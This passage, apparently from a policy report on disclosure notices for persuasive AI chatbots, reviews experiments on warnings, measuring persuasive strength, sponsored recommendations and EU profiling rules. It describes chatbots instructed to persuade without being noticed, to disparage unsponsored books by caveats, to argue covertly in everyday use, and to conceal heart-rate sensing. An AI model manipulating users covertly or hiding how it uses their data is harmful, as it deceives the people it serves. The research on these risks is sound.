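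In the first of two studies, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. The outcome measure combined four attitude questions with a choice of which charity should receive $100. The warning reduced the shift towards the chatbot's side by 1.81 points out of 100. In the second study, 1,216 Americans discussed one of 15 political topics, such as the death penalty or the minimum wage, with xAI's Grok 4.5. The general warning reduced the shift by 3.23 points, which was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053).

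Some participants in the second study read both the general warning and a specific one stating that the AI "was instructed to persuade you" to agree, or to disagree, with a given position. Together, the warnings reduced the shift by 3.50 points, which was not significantly different from the effect of the general warning alone (p = 0.86).

Pooling both studies, Orchinik and Rand estimate that warnings cut persuasion by 48.1% (confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). The general warning alone cut it by 45.9%. In raw points, the pooled reduction was about 2.1, compared with nearly 7 in the UK experiment, because the chatbots persuaded people less even without a warning.

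The 48% figure may understate the share of persuasion that the warning removed. The chatbot nearly always argued against the participant's starting view, and people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, even if nobody has argued with them. Some of the movement among people who saw no warning may therefore not have been persuasion.

The warning did not noticeably reduce trust in generative AI. Trust fell 0.83 points (out of 100) more among people who read the warning than among those who did not. This difference was not significant, and the confidence interval rules out an additional fall of more than about 2.4 points.

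### Warnings in a bookshop

Warnings had much less effect in the one experiment where people chose a product. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers of eBooks to pick a book, which they expected to receive afterwards, from a catalogue of 5,495. The software randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot that ran on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

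| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

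Random picking would have produced about 20%. The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as favoured that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

The warning and labels lowered the choice of sponsored books by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from a fall of 12.6 points to a rise of 1.1, so unlike the equivalence test in the UK, this result doesn't rule out a useful effect. But the warning and labels are unlikely to have halved the effect of the instructions to persuade. Those instructions had added 34.4 points to the neutral chatbot's 26.8%, so halving their effect would take a fall of about 17 points. One weakness is that Salvi and colleagues ran the unwarned version in January and the warned version in February, as separate studies, so chance alone did not decide who saw a warning.

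The detection score may be as low as 35.1%, even with the labels on the screen, because the survey asked whether people had noticed any *bias*. Someone could see a "Sponsored" label, consider the matter settled and answer no. Salvi and colleagues similarly suspect that people registered the label without connecting it to the chatbot's advice. A later step in the experiment supports them. Participants could swap their book for $1, and could reconsider after the researchers had explained the set-up. The share who kept the book then fell by 5.0 points among people who had seen the warning and labels, about as much as among those who had not, so they evidently learned something from the explanation that they had not taken from the labels.

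They may have learned how the chatbot treated the other books. It added caveats to unsponsored books far more often than to sponsored ones, and often gave them flat, minimal descriptions. Across the three persuasive versions, these two tactics predicted the choice of a sponsored book better than any form of praise did. The models chose their own tactics, so this is a correlation, but it suggests a flaw in the label. A shopper who sees "Sponsored" and discounts the praise for that book still has lukewarm descriptions of the other four. A more useful notice might read, "We have told this assistant to make sponsored books sound better than the rest."

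### Why the shoppers were harder to protect

| Experiment | What people were shown | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | AI label | None found, and an effect above 3.7 points ruled out |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | AI label plus the chatbot's aim, method and instructions | About 50% |
| Orchinik and Rand | General warning | 46% |
| Salvi and colleagues | Warning plus "Sponsored" labels | 17%, not significant |

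The 17% counts only the sponsored choices above the neutral chatbot's 26.8%.

Without a warning, only 22.3% of shoppers who used the persuasive chatbot reported any bias, so a warning could have told most of them something they did not already know.

A more likely explanation is that the shoppers had no position to defend. Participants in the political experiments had just stated an opinion, and many would have had reasons for it that they could use to argue with the chatbot. The shoppers had come for a recommendation and could hardly argue about five novels they had never read, especially since the researchers had asked them not to look the books up online. This explanation fits Wood and Quinn's finding that people resist most when a topic involves them.

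The shoppers also had little to lose, so it was reasonable to ignore the warning. The software picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were no worse on average than the others, and people who chose with the persuasive chatbot were about as likely to keep their book as anyone else. Real sponsored products may be worse deals. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an earlier test in which most of 23 leading models, after mild encouragement from the operator, recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much. A warning might have more effect on people who could see that following the advice would cost them that much.

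Part of the gap may also come from how the researchers measured persuasion. Someone who has just read that a chatbot will try to change their opinion may not want to admit that it succeeded, and can hide this by moving a slider a little less. People picking a book to read have less opportunity to hide that they were persuaded. The experiments differ in so many ways that nobody can yet say how much each explanation contributes. Repeating the bookshop study with sponsored books that cost more, and with shoppers who pay for them, would be a good start.

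All three experiments also prevented people from responding to a warning in the simplest way, by leaving. The UK participants had to complete two rounds of chat and the Americans three, and the shoppers had to pick a book. In the 2019 telephone sales experiment, customers were free to hang up, and simply telling them they were talking to an AI cut purchases sharply. Warnings may protect people better in ordinary life than they did in these studies, at least when people have an alternative to the chatbot.

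A shopper who keeps using the chatbot after a warning needs a way to act on it. *Just Ask for a Table* tested prompts that users could type to avoid sponsored recommendations. The best prompt cut their rate by a factor of about 47 in ten open models, and to zero in two OpenAI models. The tests did not involve shoppers, and a company could presumably instruct its chatbot to resist such requests. Still, a notice that suggested asking for a table of all the options might help more than one that only said "Sponsored".

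### Whether detail adds anything

If a general warning works as well as a specific one, the case for telling people more is weaker. The UK experiment can't settle this, because none of its participants saw a general warning. Orchinik and Rand's second study compared the two and found a difference of 0.27 points, but it was not an equivalence test. Each warning's effect had a confidence interval more than six points wide, so the study could easily have missed a difference of two or three points.

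People could also work out the detail the study tested without being told. A supporter of the death penalty who receives three messages against it doesn't need a notice to see which side the chatbot is arguing. It is much harder to judge from a single conversation how persuasive the chatbot is compared with others. The effect of disclosing which side a chatbot argues is therefore a poor guide to the effect of disclosing how persuasive it is.

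In another experiment, the content of the warning did matter. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had ChatGPT talk to 2,144 Americans about an economic misconception they held, for example that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Some participants first read a warning that the model's training data leaned against their political side, which reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 23%. A stronger version, which added the political donations of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and a photo of him with a politician from the other party, reduced the effect by 28%. Both versions reduced it significantly more than an even-handed notice that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts.

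Participants chatting about rent control could not easily have detected a partisan slant, whereas Orchinik and Rand's participants could see which side the chatbot was on. That may be why detail mattered only in the first study. But a hint that the chatbot belongs to the other party also stirs up political loyalties, and the even-handed notice was partly reassuring, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of detail.

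### Repeated warnings and useful persuasion

Each of these experiments showed people a notice in a single session. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect that the effect may weaken as people get used to the notice (habituation). The general warning seems especially vulnerable to this. If the same paragraph appears above every chatbot, including one that helps with homework, people can't use it to tell which chatbots deserve suspicion, and they will probably stop reading it. An intent notice that appears only when a chatbot has instructions to persuade would stay informative for longer. Experiments with one conversation per person can't detect this advantage, so the lack of a difference between general and specific warnings may not last.

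Warnings also weaken persuasion that people might welcome. DiGiuseppe and Robison had instructed ChatGPT to argue for the consensus among academic economists without fabricating evidence. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.86 points after the stronger partisan warning. Among people who had held the misconception firmly, 34.4% gave it up completely without a warning, compared with 22.1% after the stronger partisan warning. The people who read that warning were still paying attention, since they wrote more and argued more against the correction.

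It is harder to say whether the UK participants lost anything. The chatbot's facts were mostly accurate, but it argued for both Labour-leaning and Conservative-leaning policies and gave only one side each time. Someone who moves 13 points after hearing one side isn't clearly better off than someone who moves 6. The loss would be clearer if a health service had to show the same notice on a chatbot that explains vaccines. Ideally, a notice would make people more sceptical of misleading arguments but not of sound ones. Orchinik and Rand leave the effect on beneficial persuasion to future research.

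### What a test of a strength notice would need

The notices in these experiments were presence notices, intent notices and general warnings. No researchers in the studies described here told participants how persuasive the chatbot had been in tests. Gallegos and colleagues' phrase "expert AI model" and the "superhuman" label in StarCraft come closest, but neither included a measurement, and "expert" described the model's knowledge rather than its persuasiveness.

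Rauchfleisch and Jungherr could easily have added a notice about how persuasive their chatbot was. They knew that in the earlier study its instructions had been the most persuasive, and that the 60 policies had shown persuasion effects of 10.1 to 21.3 points. The participants read the instructions but not these results. A fourth group could have seen the same card with one more line, such as "In tests, this chatbot moved people's views by 13 points out of 100." Comparing this group with the third would show what a strength notice adds to an intent notice.

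Telling people how persuasive a chatbot is could add a good deal to a warning that it is trying to persuade them. Suppose the warning halves the persuasive effect of any chatbot. A chatbot twice as persuasive as its rivals would then move people who read the warning as much as the rivals move people who don't. A figure for persuasiveness might help people be more careful with the stronger chatbot, provided they didn't read a high figure as a recommendation.

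## Can an AI's persuasive strength be measured and stated?

The results that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr left off their card came from the largest experiments on AI persuasion so far. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue with 76,977 UK adults about 707 political issues (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025). They could measure a chatbot's persuasive strength to within a point or two, but that strength varied with the chatbot's training, its instructions and the people it talked to.

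### How to measure a persuasion effect

As in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, participants rated their agreement before and after chatting with a model instructed to persuade them. The scale here ran from 0 to 100. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

The researchers randomly assigned some participants to a control group, which had no persuasive conversation. The persuasion effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. If people who argued with the chatbot end at an average of 54 and the control group ends at 44, the effect is 10 points. Measuring only how far each person's rating moved would include changes that would have happened anyway.

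The choice of control group can greatly change the result. A conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved people 10.5 points compared with no persuasion, but only 3.6 points compared with reading a 200-word persuasive message by the same model. Both figures are correct, so a company could make its chatbot look less persuasive by publishing only the second.

### Where the strength came from

The average chatbot in these experiments moved people by 9.4 points. The table shows how much various changes added.

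| What the researchers compared | Points added |
|---|---|
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o against the August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| Reward model picking the replies, open models | 2.32 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, against "Be as persuasive as you can" | 2.29 |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Reward model picking the replies, commercial models | 0.63 |
| Personalisation | 0.43 |
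| Training on earlier successful conversations | 0.26 (not significant) |

The reward model was a second AI trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the reward model picked the one it rated most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, making it as persuasive as the much larger August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

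The two versions of GPT-4o were thought to be the same size, so Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference in their persuasiveness to OpenAI's post-training. They couldn't see what OpenAI had changed, and the gain may have been a side effect of work on something else. A company's chatbot running on GPT-4o could have become about a third more persuasive without the company changing its instructions. A tuning notice covers only deliberate work towards a goal, so it might not have disclosed this gain, but a new strength test would have detected it.

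Personalisation added no more than one point with any of the three methods the researchers tried. The methods gave the AI people's starting opinions, their written reasons and, in the later experiments, facts such as age, education and party.

A profiling notice shown alone can therefore give false reassurance. Suppose a campaign's chatbot discloses that it uses people's age and party to tailor its arguments. A cautious voter might withhold both and feel safe. In these experiments, withholding them would have reduced persuasion by less than half a point. The instruction to use facts and evidence, which the notice leaves out, increased persuasion by five times as much.

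Some evidence suggests that personalisation does make AI more persuasive. In a 2025 study led by Francesco Salvi, people debated either GPT-4 or another person online. GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human debaters when it had basic personal facts about its opponent, but not clearly so without them. Hackenburg and colleagues tested the effect of such facts more directly, by comparing the same AI with and without them rather than comparing an AI with humans. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) also cite a 2024 study by Sandra Matz and colleagues, in which AI messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than untailored ones. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues suggest that results may differ partly because researchers mean different things by personalisation.

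Age, party and a paragraph of reasons also provide much less information about someone than a year of their chat history, which none of the three methods used. The small effect may therefore not hold for an assistant that has detailed information about its user. A profile can cost people money even without persuading them of anything, for example when a shop uses it to charge them more.

### AI against champion debaters

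Most people may understand an AI's persuasive strength better from a comparison with human persuaders than from a figure like "ten points out of 100." *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues) compares AI models with several groups of people in typed conversations about ten UK policies. The study, by the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, first appeared in June 2026. Participants were not told whether their partner was human.

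| Persuader | Persuasion effect |
|---|---|
| AI models | 13.9 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Members of the public | 4.7 |

The 56 debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policies, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them then received coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. The AI still beat them by about four points after the coaching.

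The AI's advantage came largely from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the coached debaters. A company could therefore change its chatbot's persuasive strength by several points by changing the length of its replies.

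The AI was also better than human canvassers at raising money. In a separate experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with a control group, people who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more, and people who talked to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity gave 7 pence more.

### One point in eight weeks, 21 points in one conversation

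Participants in these experiments were paid to discuss the issue the AI was arguing about, whereas most people who open a chatbot want help with something else. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own AI assistant and had 3,160 Americans use it for everyday tasks. For some, the assistant covertly argued against their view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Others used an ordinary assistant for eight weeks and then had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

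The researchers then treated a proposed payment of $1,500 a month as if it were on a ballot. Eight weeks of covert arguments moved support by 1 percentage point, which was not statistically significant. A finer, three-question measure detected a small effect. The one open conversation moved support by 21 points.

The covert assistant had few chances to argue. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create openings. The rarity of mentions doesn't fully explain the gap, because the estimated effect was still only about a fifth of that of the open conversation after accounting for participants who saw none. The mentions were also short, typically totaling 54 words in a conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

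Velez and colleagues kept the covert instructions mild to avoid suspicion, and they did not use post-training to make the assistant more persuasive. A bolder company might persuade users more effectively, but at greater risk of discovery. Even with these mild instructions, participants rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

A figure for how persuasive an AI is in a single conversation suits a chatbot built to argue for something, such as one run by a campaign or a seller. A notice reading "21 points" on a general assistant with a slight political slant would greatly exaggerate the danger unless it also included how often politics comes up in the assistant's conversations.

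The size of the effect in the study also depends on the unit, so a company could advertise either of two figures. The 21 points are the change in the share of people who would vote the way the chatbot argued. On the three-question measure, the same conversation moved people by 0.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, equivalent to about 12 points out of 100.

### Writing the sentence

Suppose a campaign runs a chatbot that argues for a congestion charge, and the law requires a strength notice. The figures here are invented. A tester recruits 2,000 residents and asks whether they support the charge. Half, chosen at random, talk to the chatbot exactly as voters will use it, and the other half chat with an AI about gardening for the same length of time. The tester then asks everyone again whether they support the charge.

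About 500 people in each group opposed the charge at the start. Of these, 40 in 100 support it after talking to the chatbot, compared with 8 in 100 after talking about gardening. The notice could read:

"In a test in May, 40 in 100 residents who opposed the congestion charge supported it after ten minutes with this chatbot, compared with 8 in 100 who chatted about something else."

The sentence gives a share of people because that is easier to picture than an average shift on a scale. It covers opponents because there is most to gain from persuading them. The 8 in 100 is the control group's result. With 500 opponents in each group, the 40 in 100 has a margin of error of about plus or minus four, which is precise enough for a notice.

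In the 2026 study, 48% of people who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to different groups of humans. But counting converts includes someone who moves from 49 to 51 and leaves out someone who moves from 5 to 45, so the tester should also publish the average shift, perhaps behind a link.

The sentence states the date, topic and length of contact because the figure varies with them, and published results show by how much.

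| What changes | Persuasion effect, in points | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | 9.4 for everyone, 15.2 for people who disagreed at the start | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 |
| Instructions | 8.3 with a basic instruction to persuade, 10.6 with one to use facts | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 |
| Contact | About 6.9 for one message, 10.5 for a conversation | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 |
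| Topic | 10.1 to 21.3 across 60 policies | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr |
| Time since the conversation | 12.9 at once, 1.9 after five to ten months | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 |

Akbulut and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, and found that its results differed significantly between countries and between policy, finance and health. A figure from British voters is therefore a poor guide to how well the same model would sell investments in India.

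The sentence leaves out whether the chatbot persuades people with true statements. In the 2025 experiments, the instruction to use facts made the March version of GPT-4o more persuasive, but 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. People seem unable to correct for this. In the 2026 study, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants felt their partner had made things up. A second sentence, such as "About 4 in 10 of its factual claims were wrong", might therefore be more useful to a voter than the first, and would be harder to mistake for praise.

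### Who would have to run the test

OpenAI could not supply the congestion charge figure, because it doesn't know what instructions the campaign will write. Testing the underlying model alone wouldn't be enough either, because in the 2025 experiments a separate reward model made the chatbot more persuasive by choosing among its drafts. The test has to cover the whole system voters will use, including the instructions, any extra training and any software that selects the replies.

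The campaign has all of this but also has an interest in the result. An independent tester could run the test without the campaign's cooperation by sending participants to the public chatbot as ordinary visitors. This would also make it harder for the campaign to substitute a milder version for the test.

A large campaign should be able to afford the measurement. Participants in the 2026 study earned about £12 an hour, so paying 2,000 people for 20 minutes would cost roughly £8,000, before platform fees and staff. That is a lot of money for a small charity, especially if it must pay again after every update. A law could exempt small operators or let them use the results for a standard chatbot with fixed instructions.

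For now, measuring an AI's persuasive strength requires testing it on people. Having software count manipulative tactics in transcripts would be cheaper, but Akbulut and colleagues found that how often the model used such tactics did not consistently predict whether it changed people's minds.

### What AI companies measure

Leading AI companies assess persuasion, but mainly to find out whether a model could cause a disaster. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. The current version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026), sets a threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, where severe harm could reasonably result. The company calls the threshold exploratory. It tests models on human participants, using the methods that Akbulut and colleagues describe.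 In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) announced that the company was releasing the materials so that others could run the same studies.

Google fully reassesses a later version of a model only if it judges that the model's abilities have grown enough to undermine the earlier safety case. It bases that judgement partly on the model's size and its scores on general tests. The two versions of GPT-4o suggest that this approach could miss a gain in persuasiveness, since a model can become much more persuasive without becoming larger. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by frontierrisk, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

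OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four risk categories, on a scale from "low" to "critical", until April 2025. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company now deals with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticised the new framework for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. A client could use fine-tuning to turn an ordinary model into a specialist persuader.

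The subject partly returned in May 2026, when OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with European and Californian law, listed harmful manipulation among four systemic risks. The framework sets out three tiers of ability for each of the other risks but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. That is reasonable for influence operations, which involve many accounts and messages, but monitoring for misuse doesn't produce a figure that a voter or customer could read.

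xAI relies on a much weaker test. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports a word game in which the model tries to get another AI to say a secret word without saying it first. Grok 4.20 won 8% of its games, and xAI concluded that the model did not pose significant risks from advanced persuasion. Yet Grok 4.20 was one of the six models whose combined results beat every group of humans in the UK study. Skill at tricking a chatbot into saying a word evidently reveals little about skill at changing a person's mind.

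Even a perfect version of these assessments would not replace a strength notice. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A chatbot could be better than any human salesperson in the country at talking customers into phone contracts they don't need and still fall far below any such threshold.

### One figure for two audiences

A company that sells persuasive chatbots has an incentive to overstate their persuasive strength in sales brochures, because clients pay for it, and to understate it in on-screen notices to voters and customers, who may become more guarded. This prediction is based on incentives, not on evidence of what vendors have done, but the measurements would easily allow a company to do both.

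The vendor could get a high figure for the brochure and a low one for the notice without falsifying anything. For the high figure, it could test only people who disagree at the start, on a topic few of them have thought about, and report the change in votes straight after the conversation. For the low one, it could test everyone, on a topic where opinions are firm, compare the chatbot with a persuasive leaflet, and ask again months later.

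A regulator could fix the audience, the comparison and the timing in advance, as in the congestion charge example. It could also require the vendor to use the same figure in its sales brochure and in the notice users see. The vendor would then have a reason not to inflate the figure, which would alarm users, or to understate it, which would put off clients. This would work less well if users ignored the notice, because the vendor could then inflate the figure without alarming them. It wouldn't help at all with companies that build chatbots for their own use, because they have no clients to impress. For those companies, the regulator would have to rely mainly on the independent test.

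## Telling people how they were profiled

Lawmakers have gone further with profiling notices than with strength notices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) requires anyone who uses personal data to aim a political advert at people online to tell them which group the sponsor wanted to reach, what data it used and why it chose that group. The regulation has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that it does not govern AI chatbots, but a lawmaker drafting a profiling notice for chatbots would probably start from it.

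### What a political advert has to disclose

The regulation splits the information between a label on the advert and a longer transparency notice, which can be behind a link. The label must state that the advert is political, name the sponsor and anyone who controls it, and identify the election, referendum or law it concerns. It must also state whether the advert reached people through targeting or ad delivery. Targeting means using personal data to pick a group to reach or exclude. Ad delivery means having software use personal data to decide who sees the advert, so that it spreads further.

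Suppose a drivers' association pays for an online advert against a congestion charge. Its notice might include the lines below, all of them invented.

| What the notice must cover | What a voter might read |
|---|---|
| Sponsor | "The Open Roads Association paid for this advert." |
| Money | "It cost €4,000, out of €30,000 for the whole campaign. The money came from private donors in the EU." |
| Group targeted | "We aimed it at people aged 30 to 55 in the northern suburbs and excluded people who cycle to work." |
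| Categories of data | "We used the age, district and means of travel that you entered in your profile." |
| Goals and reasons | "We chose this group because suburban drivers would pay the charge most often." |
| Use of AI | "Within the group, an AI system picked the people most likely to click." |
| Spread | "41,000 people saw it between 1 and 14 May." |

A voter who reads this learns that cyclists are not seeing the advert, which she could not have worked out from the advert itself. The association must also point her to a page where she can correct her data or withdraw her consent. But the notice does not include any measure of how persuasive the advert is. The closest figure is a count of views and engagements, such as clicks, where counting them is technically feasible.

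The regulation also restricts the profiling itself. The data must come from the voter, who must have given explicit consent to its use for political advertising specifically. The regulation bans profiling based on sensitive data, such as a voter's religion, health or political opinions, and bans targeting people known to be at least a year below voting age.

Responsibility for the notice can be split between companies. The publisher must make sure the notice is complete but has to guarantee the accuracy of only some items, such as the cost and the number of views. The targeting details come from whoever controlled the personal data, which may be another company. If the publisher learns of a mistake and can't promptly correct it, it has to take the advert down. Journalists, approved researchers, civil society groups and rival politicians can request the targeting details for free. Data protection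 authorities can fine companies up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover for breaking the targeting rules.

A public database of all these notices would make checking much easier, but so far it is only a voluntary pilot. The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026) reports that the pilot opened on 12 October 2026, a year after the rules took full effect. Publishers will not have to use the database until its official launch, and the Commission had not yet published a date for that.

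### The largest platforms stopped selling political adverts

Google and Meta never had to produce these notices on a large scale, because both stopped selling political adverts in the EU just before the rules applied. Google stopped on 22 September 2025, according to PPC Land's *Google Ads API enforces new EU political advertising declarations*, and Meta stopped on 6 October.

Google's objections were mostly about which adverts counted as political. Writing for the company in *An update on political advertising in the European Union*, Kroeber-Riel (2024) argued that the definition could cover a huge range of issues and that there was no reliable data on local elections in 27 countries. She also warned that key technical guidance might arrive only months before the deadline. Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes guidelines before new regulation comes into force* reports that the Commission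 published its general guidelines on 8 October 2025, two days before the rules took full effect.

Meta objected more to the limits on targeting. Its *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025) argued that these limits would stop campaigns from reaching their audiences and leave people with less relevant adverts. Meta already labelled political adverts with the name of whoever paid, and kept a public library with information on targeting and spending.

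Neither statement singles out the explanation owed to voters as the obstacle, so the withdrawals are weak evidence against profiling notices. They are stronger evidence that a law combining notices with restrictions can end up with neither in effect on the platforms that withdraw.

Commentators disagree about who is to blame for Meta and Google banning political adverts in the EU. Who Targets Me, a group that campaigns for transparency in political advertising, argues in *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026) that lawmakers overreached by adding targeting limits to a transparency law. It argues that a narrower law would probably have kept the platforms in the market, and that Europe now has less transparency in digital campaigning than much of the world. In the German commentary *Mit ihrem Verbot helfen Meta und Google der AfD*, Dachwitz (2026) blames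 the companies for choosing a ban rather than following the rules. Who Targets Me's argument seems more convincing for Meta than for Google. Dropping the targeting limits would have met Meta's main complaint, but Google would still have had to work out which adverts were political.

The bans have also failed to stop all political adverts. The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) found Irish politicians still advertising on Meta in September 2026. In Germany, Who Targets Me counted a few hundred adverts that mentioned the main parties and got past Meta's ban in the months before a state election, though they reached few people and very few came from official campaigns.

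The most detailed evidence comes from Hungary's election in April 2026. Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) describes a Facebook page that ran 121 political adverts for five AI-generated videos over 50 days. Meta classified all the adverts as political and removed adverts one at a time. In 96% of observed cases, the page's operators republished the same content on the day the previous advert ended or the day after. Google removed none of the 15 adverts that monitors reported to it, though their content was much like what Meta had already removed.

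These figures measure how well the companies enforce their own bans, not whether profiling notices work. But they do suggest that a ban can leave voters worse informed about the adverts that get through, because those adverts are unlikely to carry a transparency notice. A sponsor who supplied the details for one would be admitting that the advert was forbidden.

The rules may still change. The European Commission's *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation* (2026) schedules a meeting with stakeholders for 4 November 2026, whose aims include making the law clearer and compliance easier.

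### True explanations that leave out the main point

In an audit published in 2018, Athanasios Andreou and colleagues found that Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" explanations for adverts were often incomplete and sometimes misleading. They bought adverts aimed at volunteers so that they could compare Facebook's explanations with the real targeting. Apart from basics such as age and location, Facebook revealed at most one of the traits an advertiser had selected, and it seemed to choose the most common one. An advertiser looking for people interested in a rare illness could therefore add a trait that nearly everyone shares, such as using a mobile phone, and the explanation would mention only phone use.

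Regulation 2024/900 formally addresses this by requiring the notice to give the parameters used to include and exclude people. Ad delivery is harder to explain. The regulation's preamble describes delivery algorithms as opaque and states that their effects can differ from what the sponsor intended. The drivers' association could truthfully list the suburbs and age range it targeted without knowing that the software had shown the ad mostly to men over 50.

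Researchers would find this difficult to check because the 2018 method depends on buying adverts with known targeting, and nobody can now openly buy a political advert from Google or Meta in the EU.

*Shielding Citizens?* (Dobber et al., 2023) tested notices modelled on European and American proposals for political adverts. Some made people more aware that the advert was trying to persuade them, but there was little sign that the advert became less effective. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's intent notice reduced a chatbot's persuasiveness much more, although a single advert is also less persuasive than a conversation to begin with, which leaves less for a notice to reduce.

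### A refused phone contract

EU law also requires companies to explain non-political profiling. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The right mainly covers decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects, such as rejecting a loan application. For years it was unclear how much a company had to reveal.

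The Court of Justice of the European Union answered this question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the agency told her that it had given certain data about her equal weight, and sent her information that contradicted the assessment by showing her credit standing as very good.

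An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought the agency should give her the mathematical formula, her value on each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so she could check the calculation. The Court of Justice instead held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard.

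The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her the extent to which different data would have changed the result. An invented example is, "You would have passed if you had lived at your current address for two more years." Such an explanation is more useful to most people than a formula, and it gives them something to dispute, for instance if the agency has the wrong address.

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court ruled that a company claiming secrecy must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the customer may see. The Court also ruled that EU law does not allow a blanket exclusion like the one in Austrian law, which generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

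The same arrangement would suit a tuning notice. A company could show its training records to a regulator, which could confirm that the notice was accurate without publishing the records. The process might be slow. The Austrian ruling that the agency had broken the law came in October 2019, and more than five years later the courts were still deciding what the agency had to tell her.

This right may not do much for someone dealing with the phone company's sales chatbot. If the chatbot itself refused her a contract, she could probably demand an explanation. If it only estimated the highest price she would accept and tailored its arguments to that estimate, she would be making the decision herself, so the right probably wouldn't apply. She could still ask for the estimate if the company had stored it, because the Court treats a profile that a company generates about someone as personal data.

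### A chatbot that read heart rates

People may know that a chatbot is profiling them but not see how it uses the results. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) had 24 people each hold four spoken conversations with a chatbot through a virtual reality headset. The chatbot ran on GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, and argued against the participants' opinions on subjects such as education and social media. The headset measured their heart rate and pupil size throughout.

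In two of the four conversations, the chatbot received these readings at every turn, with instructions to infer the person's state, adapt its tone and never mention the signals. In the other two, it had neither. Participants had one conversation of each kind before they knew about the sensing. The experimenter then told them that the chatbot would read their heart rate and pupil size, and they had one more of each kind.

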